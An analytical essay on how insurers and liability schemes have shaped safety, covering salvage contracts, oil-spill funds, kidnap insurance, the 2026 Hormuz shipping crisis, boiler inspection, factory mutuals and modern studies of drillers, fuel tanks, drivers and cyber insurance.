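Lloyd's Open Form, a standard salvage contract in use since the early twentieth century, lets the captain of a ship in trouble accept help without taking time to agree a price. The contract is "no cure, no pay". If the salvor saves the ship or cargo, an arbitrator in London later sets a reward based on the danger, the skill involved and the value of what was saved. If everything sinks, the salvor gets nothing. Courts make the system credible by enforcing awards and letting salvors claim against the rescued ship.

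The contract worked well for owners and salvors, but it did not reward salvors for protecting the coast. A salvor who towed a leaking, nearly worthless tanker away from a beach might prevent enormous damage and earn almost nothing, because the reward could not exceed the value of the property saved. People on the coast were not parties to the contract and had no way to add to the reward. After the *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, a new version of the form guaranteed salvors of loaded tankers their expenses and a modest bonus even if they failed. A 1989 treaty extended the idea to other threats to the environment. When British judges interpreted the treaty's payment as covering costs without profit, salvors, insurers and the clubs wrote a more generous scale of payments into their own contracts. The industry could correct the incentive faster than governments could amend a treaty,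 but its contract began to reward environmental protection only after a major spill.

Oil companies and tanker owners made a more direct promise to outsiders. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Its owner asked an American court to limit its liability to $50, the value of the one surviving lifeboat, but Britain and France eventually settled for £3 million. Governments began negotiating a treaty that would make tanker owners strictly liable and require them to insure. It was signed in 1969 but did not take effect until 1975. A second treaty, which added a compensation fund financed by oil importers, took effect in 1978.

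The companies filled the gap with two voluntary agreements. Under TOVALOP, which began in 1969, tanker owners promised to repay governments for cleaning up spills, at first up to $100 per ton of the ship's size and no more than $10 million per accident. An owner that could prove it was not at fault owed nothing. Under CRISTAL, which followed in 1971, oil companies paid into a fund that raised the total available to $30 million and also compensated private victims such as fishermen. CRISTAL applied only to oil carried in ships enrolled in TOVALOP, so cargo owners had a reason to avoid other tankers, and TOVALOP eventually covered nearly the whole world fleet.

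The companies were bargaining with governments as well as helping victims, because coastal states might have passed harsher laws of their own without some assurance of payment. By the late 1980s the companies had raised the maximum compensation under CRISTAL to $135 million, but the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 cost Exxon more than $2 billion to clean up. Both agreements ended in 1997, once enough countries had joined the treaties. Keeping them longer might have discouraged the remaining governments from joining, since their citizens could already claim from the industry.

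TOVALOP and CRISTAL are strong evidence that an industry can pay people who never signed a contract with it, but weaker evidence that it would do so without pressure, because they were interim measures until a treaty arrived. They also dealt mainly with who pays after a spill, and paying for the clean-up doesn't in itself show that fewer tankers ran aground.

### How kidnap insurers hold down ransoms

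Some harms depend on what insurers do. If one family pays a kidnapper too much, other criminals hear about it and take more hostages. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016), by Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, examines how insurers control this problem. Her summary for Good Authority, *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), cites Somalia, where a few very large ransoms led to a boom in piracy that ended only after a costly military intervention.

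Insurers at Lloyd's write or reinsure all kidnap insurance, and about 20 syndicates there compete for the business. When someone is kidnapped, the insurer sends an experienced consultant, who checks that the caller has the hostage and that the hostage is alive, advises the family or employer on how to bargain, and arranges delivery of the ransom. The consultant keeps offers high enough to get the hostage back but low enough not to attract new kidnappers. Most cases end with payments of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely.

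An invented example shows why it matters that so few insurers are involved. Suppose several more weeks of bargaining would cost $200,000 in consultants' fees, but would cut the current ransom by $100,000 and future ransoms across the market by a total of $1 million. An insurer with 5% of the market would save $150,000 ($100,000 now and $50,000 later), so it would rather settle quickly. An insurer with the whole market would save $1.1 million, so it would keep bargaining. Shortland's *Ronald Coase and Hijack for Ransom* draws on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a single firm may be the most efficient arrangement when one firm's actions impose large costs on others and agreements are hard to enforce.

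Lloyd's gets much of this benefit without becoming a single firm. Syndicates follow the same procedure and share confidential information about past ransoms. The corporation that runs Lloyd's can exclude a syndicate that breaks the rules, and an excluded syndicate would lack the information needed to price the cover. Syndicates could not rely on an ordinary contract with each other, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a rival had overpaid on purpose.

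Shortland contrasts this with kidnappings by terrorists, where the law keeps insurers out and some governments pay millions. The contrast is suggestive, but terrorists may want concessions as well as money, and governments have no obvious limit on what they can pay. The 98% figure also lacks a matched comparison group of uninsured hostages. The hostage is often not the person who bought the policy, and while long bargaining may prevent future kidnappings, it keeps the current hostage in captivity for extra weeks.

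### Did insurers close the Strait of Hormuz?

In 2012, American and European sanctions left tankers without the liability cover they needed to unload Iranian oil, according to CSIS. Some observers thought insurers had done something similar on their own in 2026. After American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed, and several P&I clubs gave notice that they were cancelling war cover in the Gulf. Morgan (2026), in *When the Underwriters Blinked*, wrote that "the withdrawal of a piece of paper", not mines or missiles, had shut the strait. CSIS also calls the loss of cover a major factor.

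The timing counts against this. Windward, a maritime data company, found that traffic fell by 80% within 24 hours of the first strikes, on a Saturday. Most clubs began sending cancellation notices on the Monday, and the cover lasted until 5 March. By 3 March only four ships a day were crossing, down from a recent average of about 77. Windward still considers insurers important, because an uninsured ship can't get a charter or finance for its cargo. Some owners may have expected the cancellations, but fear of attack was enough to explain the first collapse.

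The cancellations were also less drastic than they sound, because insurers can cancel war cover at a few days' notice and offer new terms when the danger rises. This flexibility keeps war insurance cheap in peacetime. Before the war, covering a $100 million tanker through the strait cost roughly $100,000 to $125,000, according to figures in Green's *'The market is behaving as it should'*. By mid-March it cost about $5 million, based on the 5% rate in Claims Journal's *Lloyd's CEO Says It's Critical Mideast War Cover Stays Available* (2026).

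The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents underwriters, surveyed the main war insurers at Lloyd's in the first week and found that 88% of those that replied were still willing to insure hulls. The association had an obvious interest in denying that its members had closed the strait, but Carrier Management (2026) reported that three shipowners with vessels in the Gulf privately said they were more worried about their crews than about insurance cover.

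The association also estimated that more than 60% of the ships still crossing in March had links to Iran or had negotiated its consent. This is consistent with safety from attack deciding which ships sailed. But insurance could also explain the pattern, because many ships in the sanctioned fleet don't depend on London cover.

Later months give a better test of whether insurers were keeping ships away. In early July, brokers told Bloomberg that requests for quotes had fallen while cover was still available, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (2026). If insurers had been the obstacle, owners would have been asking for cover and failing to get it. S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026) reported that by 22 July the price had risen to between 7.5% and 10% of a ship's value and underwriters had become more reluctant.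 Ten ships had crossed the day before, down from more than 130 a day before the war. Even then, carrying a large crude cargo to China earned about $21 million in freight, so a $10 million premium was painful but not necessarily prohibitive. Insurers probably did deter some voyages by then, though attacks were also increasing.

The US government had meanwhile prepared a $40 billion reinsurance scheme. *Chubb Says U.S. Hormuz Insurance Backstop Stalled* (Schuler, 2026) reports that ships were not using it by late April, because it covered only vessels in American naval convoys and there were no convoys. We therefore can't tell from the scheme whether cheaper cover would have helped. But the ships had still not returned by then, even though ordinary war cover was largely available again, at a price.

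Military protection was what changed later. Longley (2026) reported in *No Lights, No Radio* that American forces helped shippers plan routes and avoid mines from early summer, and that by October oil flows were returning toward pre-war levels. According to EconoTimes' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Recovers as Attacks Keep Insurance Premiums High* (2026), insurance was still expensive, but owners stood to make a great deal of money from the crossing. Exports were near pre-war levels in November despite intensified attacks, but Longley, Soon and MacDonald (2026), in *Iran Intensifies Hormuz Tanker Attacks Just as Oil Prices Slide*, noted signs of a recent drop.

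Insurers made the crossing much more expensive, but they probably did not close the strait, and they could not have reopened it by themselves. Governments cut off cover in 2012, but in 2026 competing underwriters could each decide whether to accept the risk, and most were still willing to at some price.

The crisis also did not test what insurers would do after an enormous loss. JPMorgan estimated the total insurance exposure of ships in the Gulf at $352 billion, according to Morgan. But marine insurers' bill had reached about $2 billion by September, Sellers (2026) reported in *Marine insurers count $2bn bill as Rotterdam gathering weighs market*. The heaviest losses fell on people who had no part in negotiating the policies. By late March at least 11 people had died, and the war had affected some 20,000 crew members.

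## Did insurers make boilers and factories safer?

A steam boiler holds pressurized water well above its ordinary boiling point. If the metal gives way, the pressure drops and much of the water flashes into steam, which can hurl the boiler through a wall. Some exploding boilers travelled half a mile or more, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for American actuaries from around 1916.

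Boiler explosions were rare in the eighteenth century, when pressures seldom exceeded 10 pounds per square inch. In the early nineteenth century engineers began to use pressures above 30 pounds, and many of their customers didn't understand the boilers. Peter Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes men who piled bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Recorded deaths in Britain rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. The early counts are too low, but from about 1840 deaths also grew faster than the horsepower of the country's fixed engines.

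### Inspection by subscription in Manchester

In January 1855, the engineer William Fairbairn persuaded 271 steam users around Manchester to form what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. In return, an inspector periodically examined their boilers and wrote a report. Fairbairn also hoped to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

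The association only gave advice, and it lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. It refused to sell insurance because its committee feared moral hazard, but steam users wanted cover. A rival company began selling insurance together with inspection in 1859, and by 1864 the association had lost so much business that it started to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

Having their own money at risk did not always make insurers inspect more diligently. Many steam users took out a policy covering perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and with so little to lose, the insurer sometimes didn't inspect.

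Bartrip reports that inspected boilers had good safety records, but gives no explosion rates for comparing them with other boilers. Even a large difference might not be due to inspection. Suppose a careful owner's boiler explodes on average once in 10,000 years and a careless owner's once in 2,500. If only careful owners pay for inspection, inspected boilers will look four times safer even if the inspectors achieve nothing. In 1870 a witness told a parliamentary committee that the firms that paid for inspection were the ones that kept their boilers in good order anyway.

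The inspectors also reached too few boilers. Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000 in 1870, and private inspectors examined fewer than 20,000 of them. They could not shut down a dangerous boiler either. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the committee that his firm could only decline to renew the policy, and that some owners had kept using boilers it had rejected, occasionally with disastrous results. Other owners would not stop production for an internal examination, so the company had to drop them as customers or inspect only the outside.

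### Why British deaths fell

Deaths from boiler explosions started to fall around 1870. They averaged 71 a year in the 1860s and 33 a year from 1881 to 1885, although industry was using many more boilers by then. Private inspection probably helped, but it can't account for most of the improvement unless it spread much more widely after 1870. If inspected boilers had been typical, preventing every explosion among them would have cut the national total by at most a fifth. Inspectors may also have improved boilers they never saw, by teaching boilermakers what went wrong.

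Better materials and construction are a strong rival explanation. From 1865 boilermakers began to replace wrought iron with mild steel, which withstands more tension. In the 1850s they had started bracing the flat ends of boilers, and in the 1870s drilling and machine riveting became normal. Bartrip adds better medical care, more careful managers and workers, and an 1880 law that made it easier for injured workers to sue, and does not try to apportion the credit. Explosions fell by only about 20% between the same two periods, much less than deaths, so the typical explosion had also become less deadly. (Part of that gap may come from better reporting of small explosions after an 1882 Act required owners to notify the government.)

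### What Hartford sold

A boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days in the 1850s, according to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, published by Munich Re, the insurer's present owner. Many people dismissed the explosions as acts of God. Munich Re says the founders of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, reasoned instead that inspection would prevent explosions, and that insurance would both guarantee the inspector's work and give the company a reason to inspect.

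Hartford's inspectors examined boilers from outside and, when the owner shut them down, from inside. They also tested some by pumping in water under pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks in this test without the violence of a steam explosion. In January 1871 the company examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), which reprints a report from *Scientific American*.

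Fitch, citing the company's magazine, reports that the yearly total had reached 178,992 defects by 1915, of which 22,077 were dangerous. The most common defect was scale, a mineral crust that keeps water from cooling the metal, so that the fire overheats it. Inspectors also found 17,843 cases of internal corrosion, which thins the plates, 1,489 overloaded safety valves, and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. These figures are good evidence that the inspectors found real dangers, but they don't show how many of the defects would have caused an explosion, or how many an attentive owner would have found without an inspector.

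The company's early prices suggest that it did not inspect boilers mainly to avoid claims. A policy on a two-boiler plant might give $4,000 of cover for $40 a year. Fitch puts the cost of inspection at about half of premiums, or about $20 here. In Britain in the 1860s, roughly one boiler in 2,000 to 4,000 exploded each year. At the higher rate, expected claims on two boilers would be $4 a year even if every explosion used up the whole policy. American boilers may well have exploded more often, but even if inspection prevented every claim, the rate would have had to be five times as high for the savings to cover its cost.

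Customers were therefore paying largely for the inspection. Fitch likewise remarks that a manufacturer gains more from preventing an explosion than from being reimbursed for one. A Canadian insurer seems to have found the same demand for inspection. Its founding records from 1875 don't mention inspection, according to HSB Canada's *Brief History*, but inspection soon became central to the business and the company added "Inspection" to its name.

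Fitch gives no accident rates for insured and uninsured boilers of the same kind. The closest comparison is with railway locomotives, whose boilers were mostly uninsured and had an unusually bad accident record. But they also work differently from factory boilers. Locomotive boilers exploded noticeably less often after federal regulators took control of their design and inspection, which at least shows that insurers were not the only ones who could inspect boilers well.

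### The New England mill mutuals

Factory fires offer better evidence that insurers changed what their customers did. In 1835 premiums were rising for all mill owners, whatever their record, according to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*. Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Rhode Island, had installed fire doors and other protections and asked his insurer for a lower rate, but the insurer refused. Allen and other owners then formed a mutual insurer that covered only well-protected factories and returned unspent premiums to its members, according to *Our history* by FM, the company that grew out of this and similar mutuals.

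Edward Atkinson, president of the Boston mutual, describes the system in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900). When the company opened in 1850, it used the older mutuals' rates, about three-quarters of what ordinary insurers charged. Members initially deposited about $1 for every $100 of cover, and over the next fifty years the company's fire losses averaged 16.5 cents per $100.

The mutuals' record is impressive, but they chose their members. Atkinson began by getting rid of poor risks when he became president in 1878, and over two years the company cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills it could not bring up to standard. The average therefore includes both mills that became safer and mills that had always been safe.

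Atkinson's accounts of particular hazards are more persuasive, because the danger disappeared from mills that stayed insured. His staff tabulated old fires and found that broken lanterns were a prominent cause, but they could not find a safe lantern in use. It took five years to develop a cheap, safe one, after which lanterns caused no more large losses. Several roofs burned before someone looked behind the boards of a surviving roof and found rats' nests made of oily waste, which can catch fire by itself. The mutuals had the boards removed.

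Insurers could also change what suppliers sold. After a fire ran the length of a weaving room, tests showed that the oil on the machinery lost 24% of its weight to evaporation in ten hours at 140 degrees, filling the air with flammable vapour. Atkinson told the makers that he would warn every member not to buy such oils. They threatened to sue, but a year later he couldn't find any of the volatile oil on the market, even for an experiment. Some members told him they had saved more on lubricants in two years than their insurance had cost.

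Automatic sprinklers took longer to gain acceptance. FM says that the mutuals championed them when they appeared in 1874, but Atkinson recalls that they attracted little or no attention before 1878 and that two of his fellow insurers opposed them. He came to believe that, as mills grew larger, the mutuals would fail without sprinklers, and he made them a condition of cover. More than half the installation work was complete in ten years and all of it in twenty. Sprinklers cost about 3 cents per square foot of floor. Atkinson thought they would have prevented each of the company's four largest losses, and he expected future losses of 10 cents per $100 or less. His judgement was informed, but he had staked his career on sprinklers and did not compare similar mills with and without them.

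The mutuals covered only about 4% of the country's insured property, and Atkinson thought their contracts unsafe in crowded city districts, where an owner had no control over the building next door. He once wrote to the mayor of Boston to explain how a fire in a badly designed new building would bring down the one opposite. The city's inspector agreed about the danger but could do nothing because the building complied with the law. Seven years later the new building burned much as Atkinson had predicted, and people died.

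The mutuals also insured property, not workers. In 1860 the Pemberton Mill in Massachusetts collapsed because of a defective iron post and then caught fire, killing scores of people. Atkinson mentions the disaster as the source of the company's only lawsuit, which was over whether the policy covered a building that had collapsed before it burned.

### Testing for everyone

Insurers can share the cost of safety research that rivals could copy if one insurer funded it alone. The factory mutuals ran a joint laboratory in Boston, published lists of reliable makers and set standards for hoses and pumps. Hose makers had been advising mills to hang up cheap hose to satisfy the insurance inspector, and much of it was worthless.

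Underwriters Laboratories did similar work for the wider fire insurance industry. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, started it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who were worried about the new electrical wiring. It tested products and let manufacturers label those that passed. A label helps buyers who can't judge a fuse or a fire door themselves, and it gives manufacturers a reason to have their products tested even if no law requires it. Electrical codes and local inspectors later relied on such labels, which gave the tests much of the force of regulation.

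### Which came first, private standards or law?

Whether governments or insurers acted first varied from place to place. On American rivers, the government acted decades before Hartford existed. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but their laws applied only to travel within each state and had little effect, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people.

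Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers to measure the effect of the federal laws. They detected no effect from the 1838 Act. The Act required inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria, and their only pay was $5 per inspection from the boat owner. It also required courts to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence, but people brought few lawsuits, partly because many owners were judgment-proof.

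The 1852 Act set up a federal inspection service that licensed engineers and tested every boiler each year with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. In the main regression, which controls for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, explosions per mile fell by about 65% after the Act and deaths by about 83%.

Those estimates probably overstate the law's effect. They use eight years of data, with no unregulated boats for comparison. A pump that kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened, had also spread just before 1852. Explosions per mile had already fallen by about 80% between the late 1820s and 1847–51, through better machinery and practice, before anyone in America sold boiler insurance. Langlois and colleagues project that without the Act the explosion rate would have been more than four times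 the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860. So the Act may partly have hastened improvements that were already under way. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federally funded research into why boilers burst may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their regressions don't test this.

In Britain private boiler inspection came before compulsory inspection and helped to delay it. A bill for government inspection failed in 1869, probably because of pressure from the private inspection bodies, and board members of one boiler insurer had gone to London to lobby against it. The chairman of the committee that rejected compulsory inspection in 1871 also sat on the committee of the Manchester association, one of the private bodies. The association did petition for legislation in 1876 and 1880, according to the Science Museum Group's archives, and its president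 sponsored the 1882 Act. But that Act provided only for inquiries after an explosion, and the private bodies helped to defeat later bills that would have required inspection or insurance. Parliament did not make regular examination compulsory for factory boilers until 1901.

Massachusetts combined the two approaches. In 1905, 39 years after Hartford went into business, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, and the explosion and fire killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack inside a seam where two plates overlapped, where inspectors could not see it. A state law of 1907 created a board to write rules for building and operating boilers, with seats for manufacturers, users, insurers and operating engineers, and it let approved insurers carry out the inspections. Ohio soon wrote its own rules. Manufacturers now might have to build a different boiler for each state, so the American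 Society of Mechanical Engineers drafted a uniform code and published it in 1915. States and cities then wrote it into law.

Private bodies supplied much of the knowledge behind these rules, but the law applied them to owners who would never have asked for an inspector. Legal force alone was not enough, as the 1838 Act showed. The law worked better once inspectors had a definite test to apply and did not depend on boat owners for their pay.

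### Why these risks were manageable

Insurers could learn about boilers and mill fires because losses were frequent. An owner with one boiler might never see an explosion, but an insurer with 10,000 could expect several a year at the British rate. Atkinson's company recorded 1,927 fires in fifty years. About 93% of them cost it less than $5,000 each and together made up only 5% of its losses, so it learned most of its lessons at little expense. Rare catastrophes don't produce such a record. Near misses, smaller accidents that share a catastrophe's causes, can partly make up for this, as the thousands of corroded plates and jammed valves did for boilers, but only if someone already knows which small failures lead to the large one.

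The causes were also easy to see on inspection. An inspector could measure a thinned plate or find a rats' nest without understanding how the whole factory worked. The crack at Brockton was an exception, and the remedy was to redesign the joint. Some catastrophic technologies may fail in equally visible ways, but inspectors of a new and complicated one may not know what to look for.

Owners had a reason to cooperate with insurers because they stood to lose their buildings and their trade. Workers could also be killed, and Munich Re describes factory owners who simply assumed that their boilers would explode and kill one or two. But a precaution that protected the boiler usually protected the workers near it too, so an owner who cared only about property still protected them to some extent. The operator of a catastrophic technology has less reason to cooperate, because its own loss might be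 a tiny part of the total.

Boiler insurers struggled to predict and cover the largest accidents. For decades they considered about $5,000 of cover per boiler enough, but the Brockton explosion destroyed some $250,000 of property. Even with fifty years of American experience to draw on, Fitch compared predicting such disasters to predicting earthquakes and advised insurers to spend their money on inspection.

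## What do modern studies find about insurance and harm?

The owners who paid for boiler inspection were already careful, so nobody can tell how much safer the inspectors made their boilers. Modern economists try to avoid this problem by finding a law that changed who had to buy insurance, or on what terms, and comparing the firms it affected with similar firms it did not affect.

### Moving the danger to firms that can't pay

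When the law increases liability but doesn't require insurance, a firm can get rid of its dangerous work instead of making it safer. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company can hand such work to a small one that has few assets and may no longer exist when the workers sue. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability law in the early 1970s to faster entry by small corporations across many hazardous industries. But we can't tell from a count of new firms whether those firms took over dangerous work from larger ones, or whether more people fell ill as a result.

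*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic pollution, is more favourable to liability. It compares American states over time as some made polluters strictly liable. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, but this result appears only when the analysis allows for pollution levels influencing which states adopt strict laws. The effects varied with firm size. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, though their number had not necessarily grown.

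Oil and gas wells offer more direct evidence of risk passing from one company to another. A well's owner is supposed to plug it once it stops producing, which costs money and earns none. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that companies often sell wells that bring in little revenue, and that these wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenues. The data cover California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized* (2026). After being sold, wells produced about as much as others and were less likely to be plugged, so the sales do not seem to be explained by small firms being better at getting oil out of old wells. Sellers may have picked wells that were unusually expensive to plug, which would account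 for some of the difference in plugging.

### Making Texas drillers show they could pay

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to buy cover for damage beyond what they could pay. According to Boomhower's online appendix, a fifth of these producers took in less than about $27,000 a year, while the largest took in more than $2 billion.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) compared firms that had to comply early in the year the state introduced the rule with similar firms that had to comply later. Each firm's deadline was its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003, in a month the regulator had assigned. Among the smallest 80% of firms, production fell by about 5% when the requirement took effect. The same comparison in the years before and after found no measurable change.

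Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28.3% left the industry in the year of the change, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at about 7%. Firms that quit without plugging their wells leave them to the state. Boomhower counted about 16 of these orphaned wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23%.

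The environmental results are less certain than the production result because they mostly compare the years before the rule with the years after it. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and barely changed among large ones. If better technology or a general crackdown had caused the drop, violations among large drillers should have fallen noticeably too.

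Much of the improvement came from a change in which firms did the drilling. Insurers based their prices on a driller's finances and safety record, and the firms with the worst records left the market. Most of their production passed to larger firms with better records. This is strong evidence that compulsory insurance can drive out firms that were profitable only because they would never pay for the damage they caused, but weaker evidence that insurers taught drillers to be more careful.

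The requirement also left some cleanup costs uncovered. *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, in the Texas Observer, describes how a driller called Weatherly went bankrupt and left the state to cover almost all of a $10 million shortfall. Weatherly's top executives had been paid $8.6 million in the year before. The Interior Department now plans to cut the bond for an onshore lease on federal land from $500,000 to $25,000, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*. If drillers on federal land respond as those in Texas did, the smaller bond will bring back some of the firms least able to clean up after themselves.

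### Pricing fuel tanks and drivers

Michigan provides a cleaner test of whether prices change how careful people are. In the late 1980s, new federal rules made owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them petrol stations, carry at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to provide it, at prices that didn't depend on how likely a station's tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, and owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged less for safer equipment.

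*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed individual stations over 14 years. After Michigan switched, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. This avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up at an average of $125,000 each. Leaks fell mainly because owners closed or replaced old tanks before they failed. Most of the older tanks were bare steel, which corrodes, and owners could nearly eliminate the risk by installing double-walled tanks that don't corrode.

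The usual problem that careful people are more likely to choose insurance hardly arises here, because any owner, careful or not, would rather use a subsidised state fund than pay for private cover. Owners bought private cover only when the fund was gone. When Michigan closed its fund, it expected a worse clean-up problem than other states, so it did not switch because its tanks were already improving. Federal rules required owners to protect older tanks against corrosion by 1998, but the neighbouring states faced the same deadline.

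Michigan was the only state that switched, so something else specific to Michigan may have contributed to the result. Owners also report their own leaks, and those whose premiums rise after a claim have a reason not to report small leaks, though the penalty for not reporting was $11,000 a day.

Stations in every state compared had insurance, and the difference was whether its price reflected the risk. Yin and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that risk-based insurance prevents more leaks than flat-rate insurance, but they don't show that either prevents more leaks than having no insurance.

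Car insurers can observe behaviour even more closely. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speeding and harsh braking, and drivers with good scores later received a discount. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after tracking, and found that drivers were 30% safer while the device was in the car.

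Safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer, but that can't explain why the same people had fewer accidents while they were tracked. The change in behaviour accounted for 64% of the gap in risk between tracked and untracked drivers, and the rest existed before tracking began. The main weakness is that few people signed up. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would need $93 to compensate for the nuisance of being tracked. Drivers who refused might have responded less to tracking, or they might have had more room to improve. A dangerous firm might have stronger reasons than privacy to refuse monitoring, so an insurer would need the power to require it.

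### Where insurance achieved little or made things worse

Drivers may take less care when an insurer covers them without monitoring them. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states as their laws changed. According to Trout, they found strong evidence of moral hazard from the spread of car insurance. Such comparisons are difficult because roads, cars and policing change at the same time as insurance laws, and at different rates in different states. Under no-fault laws, a driver's own insurer pays regardless of who caused the crash. Trout also notes that a large literature has found no conclusive evidence that these laws increase accidents.

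Pollution insurance in China has a poor record too. Trout cites *New Evidence of Moral Hazard* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that cover for frequent, minor pollution can leave firms polluting more than they would uninsured. Another Chinese study, by Shi and colleagues (2023), found at best a weak benefit. Dirtier firms have more reason to buy cover, so researchers have to distinguish firms that became dirtier after buying it from those that were already dirty.

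Trout contrasts these results with studies of oil spills and leaking tanks, and concludes that insurance works better for catastrophic pollution than for routine pollution. The tanks don't fit this conclusion well, because a typical leak cost $125,000 to clean up and thousands of leaks happened each year. A simpler explanation of Michigan's success is that a tank's age and material are easy to check and are good predictors of leaks.

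Insurers of company directors could in principle examine how a company is run and charge more where fraud looks likely. According to Trout's summary, Baker and Griffith (2006) found in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* that these insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit wrongdoing. The finding doesn't measure how much fraud they could have prevented.

The evidence on police liability insurance is more encouraging. *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (Rappaport 2016) describes how the insurers that pay when officers injure people can influence how police departments operate. Trout lists this among insurers' successes. The evidence is again qualitative. A department may rewrite its policy on car chases because its insurer asked, without anyone knowing how many lives the change saved.

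### What cyber insurers were supposed to do

Computer security is the closest recent case of insurers taking on a fast-changing technology, and governments had high hopes for the insurers. The business grew out of laws like the one California passed in 2002, which required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of the people notified sued. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute put the average company's legal costs after a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims. Insurers began to cover these costs, and later covered other attacks such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them.

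In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to enlarge the cyber insurance market, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Officials expected insurers to learn from their claims which security measures worked, and to offer discounts to customers who adopted them. Because insurers renewed policies every year, they could also change their requirements much faster than a government could change a regulation.

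The plan required insurers to know how secure each customer was. Most relied on long questionnaires instead of testing networks. The questions covered measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully report using both and still be easy to attack, because it had set up the encryption badly or forgotten to protect a few old accounts. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that brokers and customers pressed insurers to limit their checks. An insurer that asked to test a customer's network could lose the business to one that only sent a form.

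Most insurers based premiums largely on a company's revenue and industry, so a retailer that spent heavily on security paid about the same as a careless competitor of the same size.

Insurers also lacked the loss data they had expected to use. Companies had to report thefts of personal information, but they could keep most other attacks secret, and usually did. The data also went out of date because attackers, unlike corrosion in a boiler, changed their methods when companies improved their defences. In 2019 and 2020 ransomware claims rose far above insurers' predictions, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

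Insurers made the shortage of data worse through the lawyers they provided after an attack. To keep damaging evidence out of court, the lawyers sometimes preferred that investigators not record or share which safeguards had been in place. As a result, insurers' own claims files lacked the information needed to tell whether safeguards such as encryption prevented losses. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers mostly helped customers limit their liability and did little to make attacks less likely.

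They explain well why insurers found it hard to reward good security, but they don't compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so they can't establish how much safer or more careless insurance made companies. A company that turned on multi-factor authentication to get a policy may well have become safer, even if the insurer never checked its old accounts.

### Have cyber insurers improved?

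Trout replies that the industry has begun to solve its information problem. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and work with cloud providers, which can already see much of what insurers asked about in questionnaires. A cloud provider could tell an insurer about an unprotected account that the customer has forgotten. Insurers have also agreed on some required controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder.

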